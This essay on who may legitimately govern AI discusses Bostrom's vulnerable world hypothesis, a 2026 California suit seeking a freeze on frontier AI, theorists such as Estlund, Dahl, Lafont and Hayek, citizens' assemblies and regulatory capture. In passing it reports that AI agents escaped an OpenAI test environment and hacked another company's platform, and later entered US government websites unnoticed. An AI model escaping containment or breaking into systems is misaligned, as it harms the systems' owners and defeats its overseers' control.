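The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning to an extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from cheap materials ("easy nukes"). He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce a black ball, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no body can make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use such a weapon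 even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose ten million people could build the weapon and one in a million of them wants to use it, which makes ten attackers. If the police independently stop each of them with probability $r$, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - r^{10}$. With $r = 0.9$ this is about 65%, and with $r = 0.99$ it is still nearly 10%. To get the chance down to 1%, the police would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

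Bostrom describes what it might take to do that. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device round the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings for suspicious activity and alert a human officer, who could look more closely and send someone to intervene. A technology that gives states an incentive to attack one another, or to contribute to a slow disaster that none of them has an incentive to stop, would instead call for a global authority able to coerce any country that refuses to cooperate. Bostrom claims that the hypothesis, if true, gives a reason in favour of such powers, but that other reasons might outweigh it, and he does not say that governments should build all this now.

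Some of those other reasons are very strong. Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, so people would certainly be surveilled to guard against a danger that may not exist. Officials would also need these powers before the invention existed, because there might be no time to build them afterwards. They therefore could not point to the danger when people objected. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could make tyranny permanent, because its subjects would have no freer or richer neighbours to compare themselves with. Bostrom also acknowledges this danger.

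I think this last objection is the strongest one against the moral mandate. A permanent world tyranny would also be a catastrophe that people had not agreed to risk, and many of its victims would be children or not yet born. A claim not to be exposed to catastrophe therefore counts against the guardians as well as the inventors, and the question is which risk is larger. People who want emergency powers over AI face the same comparison on a smaller scale.

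### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits took the moral argument to a California court, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on the state's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, and another barring them from letting AI systems autonomously research more capable AI.

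In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs write that "Defendants must be stopped." They begin with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. They mostly quote the defendants on the larger danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

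This cleverly avoids the dispute over who knows best, since the plaintiffs need not claim to understand AI better than the companies do. But Amodei's figure is about the future of AI as a whole, not how much the freeze would reduce the risk, which a case for the freeze needs to estimate. If developers outside the suit carried on, the risk might fall only a little, or even rise if they were more careless than the defendants.

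Congress has not ordered a freeze on new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that it had stopped short of regulating the technology, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might change that. The closest proposal was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse that ban and called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, it joined three other plaintiffs in asking a judge for a freeze.

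The plaintiffs can answer that a legislature has authorised the court to act. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and legislators made it broad so that courts could deal with practices nobody had foreseen. But as with the Fable order, there may be little democratic approval for this particular use of a valid general power. The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026) points out in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that evidence of AI's dangers does not prove that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology.

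In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent*, a case about nursing home staffing, a California appeal court explained that judges may decline to give relief under this law if they would have to settle complex economic policy better left to a legislature or agency, or if an order would be too burdensome to supervise. They may not decline merely because an agency also regulates the field. The law firm Severson summarises a case in which a district attorney sued the health insurer Kaiser for failing to keep its directory of doctors up to date. The trial court was wrong to abstain, because a statute already set a clear enough standard. No comparable statute limits how capable an AI model may be. A judge who granted the freeze would have to choose a measure of capability and then supervise five developers' research, which looks much more like the nursing home case than the Kaiser case.

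The nonprofit plaintiffs also have an odd basis for speaking for everyone alive. In 2004 Californians voted to let private parties sue under this law only if they had lost money or property themselves. Swenson reports that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, which may or may not be enough to get them into court. Four days after they filed, California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same law over the July hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is explicitly on behalf of the state's people. He also asked for less than the nonprofits did. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from the risky ones.

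Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the nonprofits filed suit, before any court had ruled on their claims. A suit can still have effects without a ruling. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

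### When both sides claim a moral mandate

Some people believe just as sincerely that slowing AI down is the grave wrong. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths AI could have prevented, if nobody had held it back, are "a form of murder". If a duty to prevent killing lets the nonprofits impose a freeze without a vote, it would seem to let Andreessen's allies prevent one without a vote too. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit already brought by AI users in Florida and California, who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down together. Their complaint is about competition, not lives, but it means a company could be sued both for going too fast and for going too slowly.

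A defender's reply that only the side that is actually right has the moral mandate may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whom to obey, because both sides think they are right. The campaigners for American Prohibition were also certain. A better reply is to limit the mandate to harms that people with different values can recognise, such as killing bystanders. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI agent should not attack a hospital, so a rule against releasing agents that do so needs little moral argument. That agreement ends when the harm is a probability that experts estimate very differently, as with the freeze.

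The rescue on the railway platform is also a poor model for AI regulation. The rescuer acts once, against a danger everyone can see, and a court can judge him afterwards. An AI regulator makes rules that people must obey for years, mostly about dangers that have not appeared. A duty to rescue might justify the rescuer's act without giving anyone the power to make such rules.

### Skitka's studies of moral conviction

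The psychologist Linda Skitka has studied how people with strong moral convictions react to authorities. She calls these convictions "moral mandates", a term that refers to an attitude and not a claim to authority. She usually asks people what they think about an issue and, separately, how far their view reflects their core moral beliefs, because someone can hold a strong opinion, on taxes for example, without regarding it as a moral one.

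In an experiment published in 2001, Skitka and David Houston had participants read about a murder defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante. When the defendant was clearly guilty, participants tended to consider his death about equally fair either way. Procedure mattered more to them when his guilt was uncertain.

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen (2002) then studied a real dispute, over Elián González, a Cuban boy whose mother drowned on the way to Florida. His relatives in Miami fought to keep him from going back to his father. The researchers surveyed Americans before federal agents seized the boy, after the raid, and again after his return to Cuba. Among people with strong moral convictions about the case, the outcome they had wanted predicted how fair they thought the process had been and whether they accepted the decision. Their earlier views of the process's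 fairness were a much weaker predictor of both.

In the study closest to AI regulation, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle (2009) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults about the Supreme Court before and after its 2006 ruling that left Oregon's law on physician-assisted suicide in place. Among people with strong moral convictions, earlier belief in the Court's legitimacy did little to make them accept the ruling. They judged it by whether it matched their convictions, then revised their opinion of the Court to match. This counts against the idea that respect for an institution makes people accept decisions they dislike.

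These findings are partly correlational, since researchers cannot randomly assign moral convictions. Other psychologists also dispute how strong the effect is. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler (2008) re-examined Skitka's data and argued that fair procedures still mattered to people with moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen replied that convictions often override procedure, which is a weaker claim than that procedure doesn't matter.

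Even the modest claim casts doubt on the hope that a fair process will make an AI rule acceptable to everybody. If a court froze frontier development after a scrupulous trial, people who think delay kills patients would probably conclude that it had no right to decide, as would people who expect extinction if it refused. The nonprofits' supporters and opponents might therefore change their minds about the court's legitimacy in opposite directions after the ruling.

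All of this concerns perceived legitimacy and does not settle whether the court had the right to decide. The strength of a conviction also does not show that it is correct. An abolitionist and a planter who sincerely believed that God had ordained slavery would get the same score on Skitka's measure, even though the abolitionist was right, for reasons that had nothing to do with how strongly either of them felt.

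## The case for requiring democratic consent

People who require democratic consent think that voters, or a body answerable to them, must authorise a rule before it can bind people who object, no matter how good the rule is or how well its drafters understand AI.

### Estlund's acceptability requirement

Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that their knowledge gives them authority. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

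Estlund uses an example from religion to challenge the view that experts have authority because they are correct and everyone would do better if they ruled. Suppose one religion is true, and its followers therefore know what the state should do. If this knowledge gave them authority, they could rightly rule everyone who sincerely doubts their religion. Estlund thinks that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be mistaken, but they would still have a fair complaint, because nobody has offered them a justification they could accept.

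Estlund generalises this into the acceptability requirement, under which coercive power needs a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. Without the word "qualified", one fanatic could veto every law. Someone who wants to subordinate another race will reject any justification based on equality, and his objection carries no moral weight. But a point of view can be false and still be qualified, as the atheists' is here. The full argument has four steps:

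1. Some people know better than others what should be done.
2. Their knowledge gives them authority only if all qualified points of view could accept them as the people who know.
3. Whichever group anyone proposes, some qualified point of view could reasonably deny that its members know best.
4. So their knowledge does not give them authority.

If a panel of ten AI safety researchers had the power to suspend any model, an engineer might object that its members have exaggerated the dangers for years, and a nurse might object that they think too little about patients whom the models help. Both could be wrong, but neither is crazy or vicious, so on Estlund's account the panel's knowledge does not give it authority over them. A panel of engineers from the laboratories would face the same difficulty, because others could object that it understates the dangers.

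Estlund leaves open which features disqualify a point of view, so a regulator could declare anyone who dismisses the risks of AI unreasonable and then claim that every qualified point of view accepts its authority. Estlund replies to the charge of elitism that the only more inclusive rule would also let Nazis block a justification. That is a good reason to disqualify some points of view, but it doesn't help much in a dispute over which ones.

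Estlund also has to explain why democracy passes a test that rule by experts fails. Fairness can't be the whole explanation, because a coin toss is also fair, and hardly anyone would accept a coin toss to decide which AI models to license. People expect voters to apply some intelligence to the question. Estlund's epistemic proceduralism holds that democratic laws bind people because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view could accept. He allows that a panel of experts might be more accurate still, but the panel would still fail the test because reasonable people could reject it. A democratic vote doesn't require anyone to concede that a neighbour is wiser.

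### Dahl on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that the required experts exist. He used the term "guardianship" for rule by a minority thought specially qualified in knowledge and virtue. He tested the idea on nuclear weapons because he thought they offered the best case for it, since few subjects are as technical and none has larger consequences. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile and drew from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, begins with the moral questions that any nuclear policy has to answer, such as whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, which targets it may aim at when nearly all of them have civilians nearby, and when it would be better to surrender. Physicists and generals have no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspected that their specialization might even dull their moral sense.

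A defender of guardianship can propose training people in both technical and moral matters. Dahl answered that no discipline combines the two. He suggested asking anyone who claimed to have mastered such a discipline to propose policies in a dozen fields, and having specialists in each field grade the answers.

He thought the experts' advantage shrinks further when a decision involves both uncertainty and a trade-off between values. For example, he compared a strategy that will probably prevent nuclear war indefinitely, but would kill nearly every American if it failed, with one that is much less likely to prevent war but would limit the deaths to about a quarter of the population. AI policy could involve a similar choice if one licensing rule left a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that kills 100,000 people, and another left a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that kills 1,000. The expected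 number of deaths is 100 under either rule. Security researchers may be the only people who can estimate these figures, but their training doesn't help them judge whether a country should accept more frequent attacks to make the worst one less likely.

Experts can also be as inconsistent as anyone else. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When the psychologists described the same programmes by the number who would die, most chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

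A strong reply to Dahl is that if experts are no better than other people at moral judgment but know the facts better, they should still make better decisions overall. His list of expert blunders does not refute this, because he does not compare them with the public's blunders. One of his examples is the American decision to put several warheads on each missile, which the Soviet Union copied and the Pentagon later wanted to reverse.

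Dahl's better answer is that the people could take power back from guardians only by revolution. He also saw no reliable way to choose guardians or to dismiss those who turned out badly. He concluded that a poor democracy is a misfortune for its people, but a poor dictatorship is much worse. This part of his case counts heavily against Jeffrey's panel of scientists, who would choose one another and suspend models without any minister's approval, but not against an AI agency that a legislature can overrule or abolish.

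### Equality and deference

Thomas Christiano, whose factory example challenged Raz's theory, defends democracy on grounds that do not depend on its getting the right answers. *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what this requires, and each tends to see the common good from his own position. A software engineer who has never feared losing his job to a machine may in good faith underrate that harm, and a translator may overrate it. If the engineers decide for everyone, the translators have reason to suspect that the rules reflect the engineers' lives, and they can see that society gives their judgment less weight. Christiano thinks people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which he calls public equality. An equal say in making the law achieves this even when they disagree about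 what the law should be.

Public equality also limits what a majority may do. A legislature that took away some people's votes or basic liberties would violate the equality that gives it authority. On Christiano's view, a legislature could legitimately order a laboratory to test its models but not forbid the laboratory's staff to criticise the order.

Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects to what she calls blind deference, or obeying people whose decisions one can neither influence nor contest. Ordinary trust in experts is different because a patient who takes a pharmacist's word can still ask another pharmacist, complain to the regulator or sue. Citizens under an unaccountable expert body are closer to Jeffrey's students, who must obey the laboratory director without being able to understand her reasons.

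Lafont thinks blind deference is unwise as well as unequal. The people in charge may not share the values of those who obey them, and many policies work only if the public comes to agree with them. If most users of AI companions think a ban is silly, many will download a foreign model instead. On her account, reformers cannot skip the slow work of changing their fellow citizens' minds.

A critic could say that people in a democracy must defer in much the same way, since those who lose a vote must obey and one ballot among millions changes almost nothing. Lafont would answer that the losers can reopen the question in court, in the press or at the next election. For AI, they can do this effectively only if they can see the evidence, and in the Fable case even Anthropic had to guess what it was contesting.

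### Overriding firms and overriding the public

These arguments make it fairly easy to justify overriding a company. If Congress required a licence for powerful models and OpenAI objected, the company would be like anyone else who lost a vote. Its staff can vote, and it can lobby and testify. Its technical knowledge is a good reason to hear it but gives it no veto. The law would normally bind the company even if Congress had set the licensing threshold in the wrong place. Estlund makes a similar point about a taxpayer who objects to an unjustly high tax, gets a proper hearing and loses, but still has to pay, within limits.

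On this view, overriding the public is much harder to justify. Officials who think voters underrate the risks of AI may publish their tests, make speeches and ask the legislature to act. If the legislature refuses, they have to keep trying, even if they are right and the delay is dangerous. Supporters of expert or moral mandates regard this as the view's great defect, and its defenders have to admit that people might die during the delay.

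Requiring democratic consent still allows legislators to pass an unpopular AI rule and defend it at the next election, because voters chose them to make such decisions and can replace them. It prohibits imposing a rule that no accountable body has authorised or that voters cannot undo.

### Lippert-Rasmussen's objection

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the acceptability requirement does not block every form of epistocracy. Estlund relies on the claim that qualified people cannot agree on who the experts are, but some unequal arrangements do not require such agreement. John Stuart Mill, for example, proposed giving extra votes to the educated. Most people accept that education tends to improve judgment, whatever they think of any particular expert.

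Estlund can reply that a democratic procedure, like a jury, is neutral between social groups. Graduates are richer than average and may share blind spots that cancel out the benefits of their education, so a qualified objector could reject Mill's scheme.

The reply fails against an enfranchisement lottery, in which a government would draw a few thousand citizens at random, teach them about AI for a month and let only them vote on the rules. These voters would have the same mix of incomes and backgrounds as everyone else, and nobody would have to call them wiser by nature. The acceptability requirement therefore probably does not establish that everybody must have an equal vote on AI. But it is still an objection to a panel of AI researchers, who are neither a random sample nor uncontroversial.

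Lippert-Rasmussen argues that expertise need not bring authority, because the available options can depend on who is choosing. Suppose a legislature can combine safety tests with money for hospital security, while an expert panel can only suspend models or leave them alone. If the legislature's options are worth 3, 7 and 9 points and it picks the second best, it gets 7. If the panel's options are worth 2 and 5, it gets only 5 even by choosing perfectly. The argument can also favour the experts, since firms might share secrets with a panel that they would never share with a legislature, which would give the panel better options. Knowing more therefore isn't always enough to justify authority, and someone still has to compare the two bodies case by case.

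### Whether voters know enough

Voter ignorance is a more serious problem for Estlund than for Christiano, because Estlund's theory requires democracy to do better than chance. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 1,000 voters, the number Estlund uses, it is right only about 73% of the time, so the effect needs a bigger group than he suggests. But if each of the 10,000 voters is right only 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Estlund declines to rely on the theorem, partly because shared prejudices can make voters less accurate than chance.

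He points out instead that parents do poorly when pollsters quiz them on facts about raising healthy children, yet few people conclude that parents can't raise children. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because parents see every day how their decisions turn out, whereas voters may never learn whether an AI rule prevented an attack. A better test is to give ordinary people time and evidence on a technical question and see how well they judge it.

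### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards.

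The Cambridge city manager told the council in a 1976 letter that he had rejected a board made up of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. Others had wanted a board of scientists. He appointed residents who did no scientific research, though several worked in public health. Science for the People counted nine appointees, while Cambridge Day puts the number who did the work at seven. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician.

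The members met twice a week for four months and ran their hearings like a trial. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 they concluded unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency for medical research. They allowed experiments in laboratories with the second-highest of four containment levels. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, both said the board had impressed them, The Harvard Crimson reported that month.

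The decision still belonged to elected politicians. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes a stormy meeting in February at which Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's recommendations. The city's rules went beyond the federal ones in some ways. According to the National Library of Medicine, they required safety training for staff and representation for laboratory technicians on the committees that supervised the work.

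The board had to choose between experts who contradicted each other, which Viehoff thinks laypeople are bad at, and it satisfied scientists on both sides. The extra protection for technicians also suggests that its members considered who would be most exposed to a leak. A sceptic could still object that the board mostly copied the experts' guidelines, so its success proves little about lay judgment. This objection has some merit, and looser rules probably would not have led to a catastrophe either. The process took about seven months from moratorium to ordinance, a long time in the development of AI.

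### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Several governments and universities have since tried something similar with AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that researchers at the Swiss technical university held in November 2025. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies. Of the 177 people who offered to take part, they chose 40 by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and politics. Over four days, the participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, worked in small groups, chose five priorities and voted on final wording.

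The members' 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In an exit survey, 39 members reported a more favourable view of AI on average than before, a statistically significant shift. But they had spent four days as guests of an AI centre, and without a control group it is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of being hosted by the centre. One proposal called for secure research funding and named the host university as a possible recipient, although members rated the organisers as highly neutral.

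The same month, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the participants as nationally representative samples. They read briefing materials that academics and nonprofits had checked for balance, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups online. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as user approval before an agent completes an action. Meta, Microsoft and other companies collaborated on the forum, so it is a poor guide to whether the public would want these products restricted altogether.

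Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an earlier poll that gives stronger evidence about changes of opinion because it had a control group. Participants deliberated on using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole, and they became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses. This weakens the argument of regulators who say that the public would back stricter rules if it understood AI better, though informed citizens may want both more AI and more rules, as the Swiss members apparently did. None of these forums focused on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and opinion on those might move the other way.

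Laypeople can also notice things that specialists overlook. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked 29 residents, chosen by lot, to spend about 40 hours considering the county's use of AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* quotes an AI entrepreneur who spoke to them. He was used to questions about procurement, but the residents asked him whether a system could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate", and whether a resident would ever learn that an algorithm had affected her permit. They recommended that people, not AI alone, make decisions about anyone's rights or benefits.

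Forty or even 500 citizens can show what an informed public might think, but the rest of the public has not authorised them to decide. Lafont therefore opposes giving such assemblies binding power, since everyone else would have to defer blindly to strangers. Snohomish County's council promised only to receive the proposals and respond to them, whereas France's president promised a climate convention of 150 citizens in 2019 that he would pass on its proposals "without a filter". Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that the convention produced 149 proposals and that the government did not adopt most of them in their original form. On Lafont's view, the president's promise was a mistake, because an elected parliament should have been free to reject the proposals and explain why.

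### People abroad and people not yet born

Even a perfectly informed national vote leaves out most of the people a disaster could harm. Van Buuren points out in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that if every American and every Russian voted on nuclear war, only about 6% of humanity would have a say. A vote on AI in both the United States and China would cover a little over a fifth of the world's population, and China's citizens cannot vote their government out.

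People abroad cannot vote on a country's AI rules, but that does not strengthen the case for experts, since a panel of scientists would represent even fewer people. Still, someone who requires democratic consent for a rule may have to admit that voters can wrong those abroad by rejecting it.

No institution can obtain the consent of people not yet born, but one can advocate for them without having the power to issue orders on their behalf. In Wales, a commissioner for future generations can review and advise public bodies but not overrule them.

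For people abroad, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of both laboratories and governments. Landemore and Tang think most laboratories and countries would prefer to slow down together but will race if they doubt that the others will hold back. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk limits cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly of ordinary people from around the world might be a witness that all sides trust. Lafont's objection applies more strongly here, because almost no one on earth would be a member of the assembly. A Kenyan farmer whom the lottery did not select could expect the assembly to include people like her, but she could not vote them out if they chose badly.

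## The case for leaving decisions to developers and users

People who would leave most decisions about AI to its developers and users object that expert agencies and legislatures both make one decision for everybody, far from where people build and use the technology. They also think a rule needs a strong justification even if a majority wants it, because someone who writes software or asks a chatbot a question is exercising a freedom he already has.

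### Hayek and scattered knowledge

The classic argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's attack on central economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how a society can use facts that no single person knows. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. They can't pass most of this on to a planning board, because the board would need statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the board has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns from prices what he needs to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing why.

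Suppose a safety agency finds that a chatbot gets 2% of medical questions wrong. One nurse uses it only to check sums that a colleague will check again, while another works on an island and has nobody else to ask. A single rule would treat them alike, and the agency could not write a separate rule for each because it doesn't know about either nurse.

Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Viehoff raised the same objection seventy years later. Whether a model can help someone break into a hospital network is largely a scientific question. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to let nurses and their employers decide how to use a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to let an AI laboratory decide whether its model's hacking abilities are too dangerous to release.

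His argument also supports having many separate decision-makers. He called handing planning to organised industries a halfway house that few people like when they see it, and equated it with monopoly. A few laboratories setting the rules for everyone who uses their models is uncomfortably close to that arrangement.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has turned similar ideas into advice for legislators. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may generally try new technologies and business models without asking permission first, and the law treats an innovation as innocent until someone proves it guilty. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as holding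 a product back until its maker can prove it harmless. Many supporters of precaution ask for less. The 1998 statement that Thierer quotes as the classic version says only that people should take precautions against a threat even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

The two defaults lead to different decisions when there is little evidence. Suppose a start-up wants to sell an AI tutor and nobody knows whether it will damage children's concentration. A precautionary regulator would make the company wait for a study. Thierer would let it sell the tutor until critics could show a real risk and weigh it against the product's benefits. He thinks engineers learn what is wrong with a design mostly by watching it fail, so rules written in advance will target some problems that never appear and miss others that nobody foresaw. He adds that old rules tend to stay in force, citing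 a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that American officials had never updated 68% of federal regulations. He would rely mainly on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law to deal with harm after it happens.

Thierer allows the strictest precautions when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or directly threatens life. Because he joins these conditions with "or", an unlikely catastrophe might qualify. In 2022 he thought autonomous weapons met the test and the vast majority of AI did not. Someone could therefore accept permissionless innovation for AI tutors and still want licences for the most capable models. That person would disagree with Thierer about how likely a catastrophe must be for the exception to apply, and about who decides that.

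More recent statements of the view also accept some rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), Thierer urged Congress to stop the states from regulating frontier models, arguing partly that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal ones. But he wanted a federal centre to oversee the models' safety and accepted that Congress might add transparency requirements. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, grants that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, but objects to rules that cover everything called AI when the risk arises at a particular point. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, concedes that legislating about technology is sometimes sensible, but holds that more often "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

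Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), McCune (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Empire* that regulators should have to prove a rule is necessary before founders have to justify a product, and that rules should cover how people use AI, not how companies develop it. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, also from a16z, nonetheless calls for a federal law that protects people from AI-related harms.

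### Risks that people take for themselves

Thierer's argument is moral as well as practical. He says in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that permissionless innovation "is just about freedom". The freedom view is probably strongest in cases like that of a woman who has to wait four months to see a specialist and asks a chatbot to explain her scan. She knows how hard the wait is and how much she would mind a wrong answer, and she is the one who would suffer from it. Hayek's argument, Mill's harm principle and Raz's independence condition all support letting her ask.

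However, she can only accept a risk she knows about, and the developer may be the only one with figures on how often the chatbot misreads scans. A rule requiring the company to publish them would help her choose, so it would be odd to oppose that rule in the name of her freedom. Her right to take the risk also does not entitle the company to decide for her that it is worth taking.

### Do developers know best?

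Developers have advantages over officials, including training data, records of how people use their models, and staff who have worked on those models for years. McCune complains that regulators with "zero firsthand experience" design innovation policy, and compares this to letting people who have never filed a tax return write tax law. The Fable order illustrates his complaint, since Anthropic could explain the jailbreak in detail and officials did not do so in their letter.

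But developers can know more than the government and still know too little. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that the company did not notice at the time.

Many developers also say they should not decide alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a July letter in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the government for the means to slow AI down if necessary. In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later asked for strict limits, all on the same day.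 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that government should have the power to block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

Anyone who opposes regulation because developers know best has to explain why developers are wrong when they support it. The usual explanation is that they are looking after their own interests. That may be so, but those interests could also distort what developers say when they oppose a rule.

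### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had already accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. The term comes from economists and political scientists who assume that officials respond to incentives like anyone else. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. An airline may gain millions from a rule that keeps out a competitor, so it hires lobbyists, while passengers, who each lose a few dollars, do nothing. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in forty years never let a new company join the major American airlines.

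Rules can shut out small firms even if nobody intends it. Suppose every developer has to pay $2 million for safety tests. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 40% for a start-up that takes in $5 million. McCune blames this effect for the closure of more than a thousand small American banks after Congress tightened financial regulation in 2010. The number of small banks had been falling since the 1980s, which weakens his example, but the arithmetic holds for any fixed cost. This burden is also a reason to exempt small developers, and a licensing threshold based on computing power would exempt most of them.

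Some people who want AI regulated also distrust the industry's role in regulating it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, are eroding their commercial lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

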